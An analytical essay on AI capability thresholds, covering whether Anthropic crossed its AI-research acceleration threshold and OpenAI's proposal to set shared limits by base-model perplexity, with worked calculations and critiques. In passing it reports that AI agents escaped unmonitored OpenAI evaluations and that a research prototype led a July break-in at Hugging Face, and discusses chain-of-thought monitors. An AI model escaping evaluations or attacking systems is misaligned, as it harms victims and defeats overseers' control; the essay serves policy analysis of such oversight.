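Anthropic judged in July that Opus 5 was below the threshold, and in September that Opus 5.5 was too. In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic explains that the model was at or slightly above the level of Mythos 5.1 in AI research but remained far from substituting for the company's scientists and engineers, and that internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". It adds that external testing was consistent with this.

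Whether a model can substitute for staff is close to the question in the old threshold, and METR had already objected that research could speed up long before a model could do that. External testers who work with one model can't observe how fast the whole company is moving. The judgment about the doubling therefore rests mainly on the internal measures.

Those measures were already rising. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate in the Opus 5.5 card was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The figure in the later Haiku 5.5 card was 1.7. METR's figure was higher, at 1.9, partly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

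METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thinks the public version of the report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from it in early November that Anthropic had crossed the doubling threshold.

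Within days, Anthropic changed its position on whether it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the documents for the company's planned share offering. In an early November version, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it filed an amendment stating that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on observations of current ones.

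Zinner points out that the two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The other thresholds concern what a model can do, such as break into a network, but this one has come to concern the pace of progress at a company or across the industry. Anthropic still reports a verdict in each model's system card, and a reader who saw only the Mythos 5.2 card would not learn that the company had crossed the threshold.

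If the July models had already crossed the threshold, as METR thinks they may have, the trigger came up to four months late. At twice the old pace, four months brings as much progress as eight months did before. Not all experts expected the acceleration. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Outsiders can't easily repeat the assessment. METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so a second group of raters could not work from the same material. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is fair, since the threshold is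 meant to limit acceleration, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

The part of the rule about what Anthropic expects can take effect before AI research accelerates. A measured trend responds only afterward, because a new model's score reflects the tools that researchers had while building it. The floor proposed by Anterola and colleagues has this delay, as they acknowledge. But nobody can check an expectation on the day a company announces it. Anthropic could make this one testable by giving an outside body the scores it expects over the next year, with dates, to publish once the models are out.

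## OpenAI's proposed thresholds based on perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposed capability thresholds that all developers would share. Before going beyond each one, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards. The criteria at the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI wants to define the thresholds by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. It did not name those evaluations or give a number for any threshold. The proposal is still a draft, whereas outsiders usually see a threshold only after a company has adopted it.

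The idea comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November along with the perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5.

### How to calculate perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. If it narrows the choice to ten equally likely tokens each time, its perplexity is 10. If it always predicts the right token with certainty, its perplexity is 1.

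OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a line of code probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The values of −ln p are 0.11, 0.69, 0.69 and 2.30, so the log-perplexity is 0.95 and the perplexity is e^0.95, or about 2.6. If a better model raises the last probability to 0.2 and leaves the others unchanged, the log-perplexity falls to 0.78.

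### What OpenAI published

Pachocki gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. Other models appear on a graph. He writes that "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged below 0.8. He expects more between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76, and would be about 50% for a model between 0.68 and 0.7.

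The figures are for base models, which have finished pretraining but have not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason at length. OpenAI tested them on a fixed snapshot of company code that it kept out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki chose this text because OpenAI relies on it most. But outsiders cannot verify the figures, as the Greek news site InfoCom notes, citing TechCrunch.

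In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi reads the graph as nearly flat for the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and as improving quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. Pachocki attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. According to Zvi, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Zvi doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits its sample of held-out text is small.

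Sample size could matter a great deal for a threshold. Suppose −ln p has a standard deviation of 1.5 from one token to the next. With 10,000 independent tokens, the average would be accurate to within about 0.03 either way, which is more than the width of Pachocki's window. With a million tokens, the margin would be 0.003. The error is smaller when testers compare two models on the same text, because the hard passages are the same for both.

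### The case for perplexity

Developers can measure perplexity during training, whereas most of the tests in earlier cases required a finished model. They could therefore stop a training run before it crossed a threshold. Perplexity also changes gradually, so developers can see a threshold approaching. The benchmarks researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely too easy by the time of GPT-4, but perplexity still distinguishes the models of 2026.

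Perplexity also reflects better algorithms, which a limit on training compute does not capture. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Zvi considers perplexity much better than compute alone, though they are unsure it is exactly the right measure. The employee was writing in a personal capacity under the name Tenobrus. Pachocki adds that perplexity works as a measure regardless of how much of the research AI has automated. A perplexity threshold would therefore avoid the dispute over how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI.

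OpenAI's statement also calls for limits on how smart AI becomes "relative to people". Perplexity is less suitable for this. OpenAI describes it as the closest approximation of a model's IQ, but a log-perplexity of 0.7 does not show how the model compares with a programmer or a biologist.

### Past models on the series

The table combines the published figures, Zvi's reading of the graph, and OpenAI's earlier designations. The entries without a number are rough.

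| Model and release | Log-perplexity of the base model | Designation or incident |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 2022 | 0.99 | None, as OpenAI had no thresholds yet |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 0.91 | None, for the same reason |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Probably close to GPT-4 | High for biology, as a precaution |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Similar to GPT-4.5 | High for cybersecurity |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Roughly 0.82 | High for cybersecurity, and a minor part in the Hugging Face break-in |
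| Astra, September 2026 | Probably below 0.8 | Critical for cybersecurity |

A threshold of 0.85 would have caught Sol before its June release, and so before the July break-in. It would also have caught Astra, but probably not GPT-5. A threshold high enough to catch GPT-5 would probably also have caught GPT-4, since they seem to score about the same. Whether GPT-5 counts as a miss depends on the answer key, because OpenAI designated it without definitive evidence that it was dangerous.

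A threshold of 0.8 would probably have separated Sol, which OpenAI rated High, from Astra, which it rated Critical. But it would not have flagged Sol before the break-in. The main attacker in July was a research prototype whose perplexity OpenAI does not appear to have published, so nobody outside the company can tell which threshold would have flagged it.

Both numbers were also chosen with hindsight. In 2025, someone looking at the nearly flat part of the curve would have had no good reason to choose 0.85 over 0.75. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale, and Pachocki agrees that this wasn't clear in advance. Zvi also asks how much of the link between perplexity and mathematical ability exists only because the models were improving in every way at once. A threshold based on release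 date would sort most of the models the same way.

OpenAI could test Pachocki's expectation more rigorously by predicting which capabilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.7 and giving the predictions to an outside body before a model reaches that range. At present, almost any new ability in that range would seem to confirm his expectation.

To help, an earlier trigger would also need to lead to the right safeguards. Before the break-in, OpenAI had not been monitoring the evaluations in which the agents escaped. A developer could prove that it can monitor a model and still leave the monitor off during a test, so the first threshold would need to require both the ability to monitor and its use during tests. Pachocki suggests that one possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. International Business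 Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that his proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

### How far apart to set the thresholds

No model can reach a log-perplexity of zero, because some choices in a text are unpredictable. Nobody knows the lowest possible score. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in intelligence.

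This makes it hard to space successive thresholds, because equal steps on the scale could allow much larger jumps in ability later on. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08, and a model that went from 0.76 to 0.69 would improve by 0.07. If the lowest possible score were 0.6, the first improvement would have removed 21% of the avoidable error and the second would remove 44%. If it were 0.3, the figures would be 12% and 15%.

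### Better reasoning from the same base model

Perplexity does not reflect improvements that developers make after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity.

The EU's compute limit missed DeepSeek-R1, which reasoning training had made competitive with the best models. A threshold on its base model's perplexity would have given the same result before and after that training.

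OpenAI's models suggest that the effect is large. GPT-4 scored about 126 on Epoch's capability index, and GPT-5, released while perplexity was barely changing, scored 150. Zvi concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reasoning and other training done after the base model.

The July break-in raises the same problem. If OpenAI trained persistence and group work into the prototype after pretraining, as seems likely, the base model's perplexity would not have reflected them.

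OpenAI proposes using other evaluations as well, but does not explain how to combine them with perplexity. If a model crosses the threshold when either perplexity or another evaluation reaches its limit, the other evaluations can catch a model like DeepSeek-R1, but there will be more false alarms. If both must reach their limits, a strong reasoning model built on an older base could be missed. The first rule seems safer, but it makes the result depend again on the capability tests that perplexity was meant to improve on.

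### Comparing laboratories

Companies train on different data and test on different text, so their perplexity scores are not directly comparable. A model trained on a lot of code will predict OpenAI's code better than one trained mainly on books, even if the two are equally good at biology.

Companies also split text into tokens differently. Suppose one method splits a file into 300 tokens and another into 250, and two models predict the whole file equally well, so the sum of −ln p is 240 for each. Dividing by the number of tokens gives a log-perplexity of 0.80 for the first model and 0.96 for the second. That gap is twice the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although neither model is better. OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Zvi reports a concern that the published series may not correct for this. If the newer method produces fewer tokens, the flat part of the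 curve could hide some progress.

Microsoft could compare one of its models directly with OpenAI's because it had permission to use OpenAI's test text and splits text into tokens in the same way. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported that MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on the text, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. He called this a special case and suggested that other companies might have to report bits per byte, which is the total prediction error divided by the length of the file instead of the number of tokens. Both models in the example above would then get the same score.

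MAI-2 would be a useful test case because a threshold of 0.85 would put it in the same category as Sol. Testers could check whether Microsoft's finished models are about as good at hacking as Sol. If they are much weaker, the classification would count as a false alarm.

A binding limit would also give developers a reason to score badly. A company could leave certain code out of its training data, which would worsen its score on a code test without making the model much less capable in other areas. Testing on several kinds of text, and keeping some of them secret, would make this harder.

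### Replies from researchers and other companies

METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural measure to track and base limits on, and hopes other companies will follow OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score does not prove accuracy.

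Anthropic is the most important company missing from the comparison. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, suspects that METR's unredacted report on Anthropic contains equivalent figures, though he has no inside information. He wants Anthropic to publish them whether or not it supports a limit based on perplexity. Zvi agrees, but notes that securities law may make disclosure difficult because Anthropic had just sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December.

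### Amodei's proposals of the same day

A few hours before OpenAI's statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published five principles for US legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists them as risk assessments before companies train models or use them internally, independent testing, evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies, limits on using new models to build their successors, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing.

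The last principle is close to OpenAI's proposal. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the principle would allow a model's training or deployment to be blocked if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Amodei does not appear to have specified a measure or a level, so neither company's November proposal contains a threshold that outsiders can apply to past models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June Anthropic proposed using training compute, along with revenue or research spending, to decide which developers new rules should cover, and eventually replacing compute with criteria based on capabilities.

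Amodei's limit on building successors is more specific. It would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve future ones, and Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself. A regulator wouldn't have to decide how dangerous a model was to check whether the company had waited. But the law would still need a criterion for which models count as powerful, and perplexity could be part of it.

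Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, thinks that slowing development is not enough. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

### What outsiders need to run the test

To test a perplexity threshold on past models, outsiders would need OpenAI to release:

- the exact score of each base model, the date it finished training and the products built on it
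- scores from during training, to establish when each model would have crossed a proposed threshold
- the size and date of the test text, how much of it AI wrote, and how far scores vary between samples
- each model's method of splitting text into tokens, and its score in bits per byte
- scores on other kinds of text, because predicting code may be a poor guide to biological ability
- results from the other evaluations, including for models that OpenAI judged harmless

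The share of AI-written code matters because models may predict text by similar models more easily. The training dates also matter because a base model can exist for months before its release, and some models, like the July prototype, never have a release date.

OpenAI has good reasons not to publish its own code. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposal could instead measure each company's base models on the same secret text and publish only the scores. Outsiders could start without any company's permission by measuring the perplexity of open-weight base models. They could set a threshold using models from before 2026, then check whether it identifies the later models that do best on independent hacking and biology tests.
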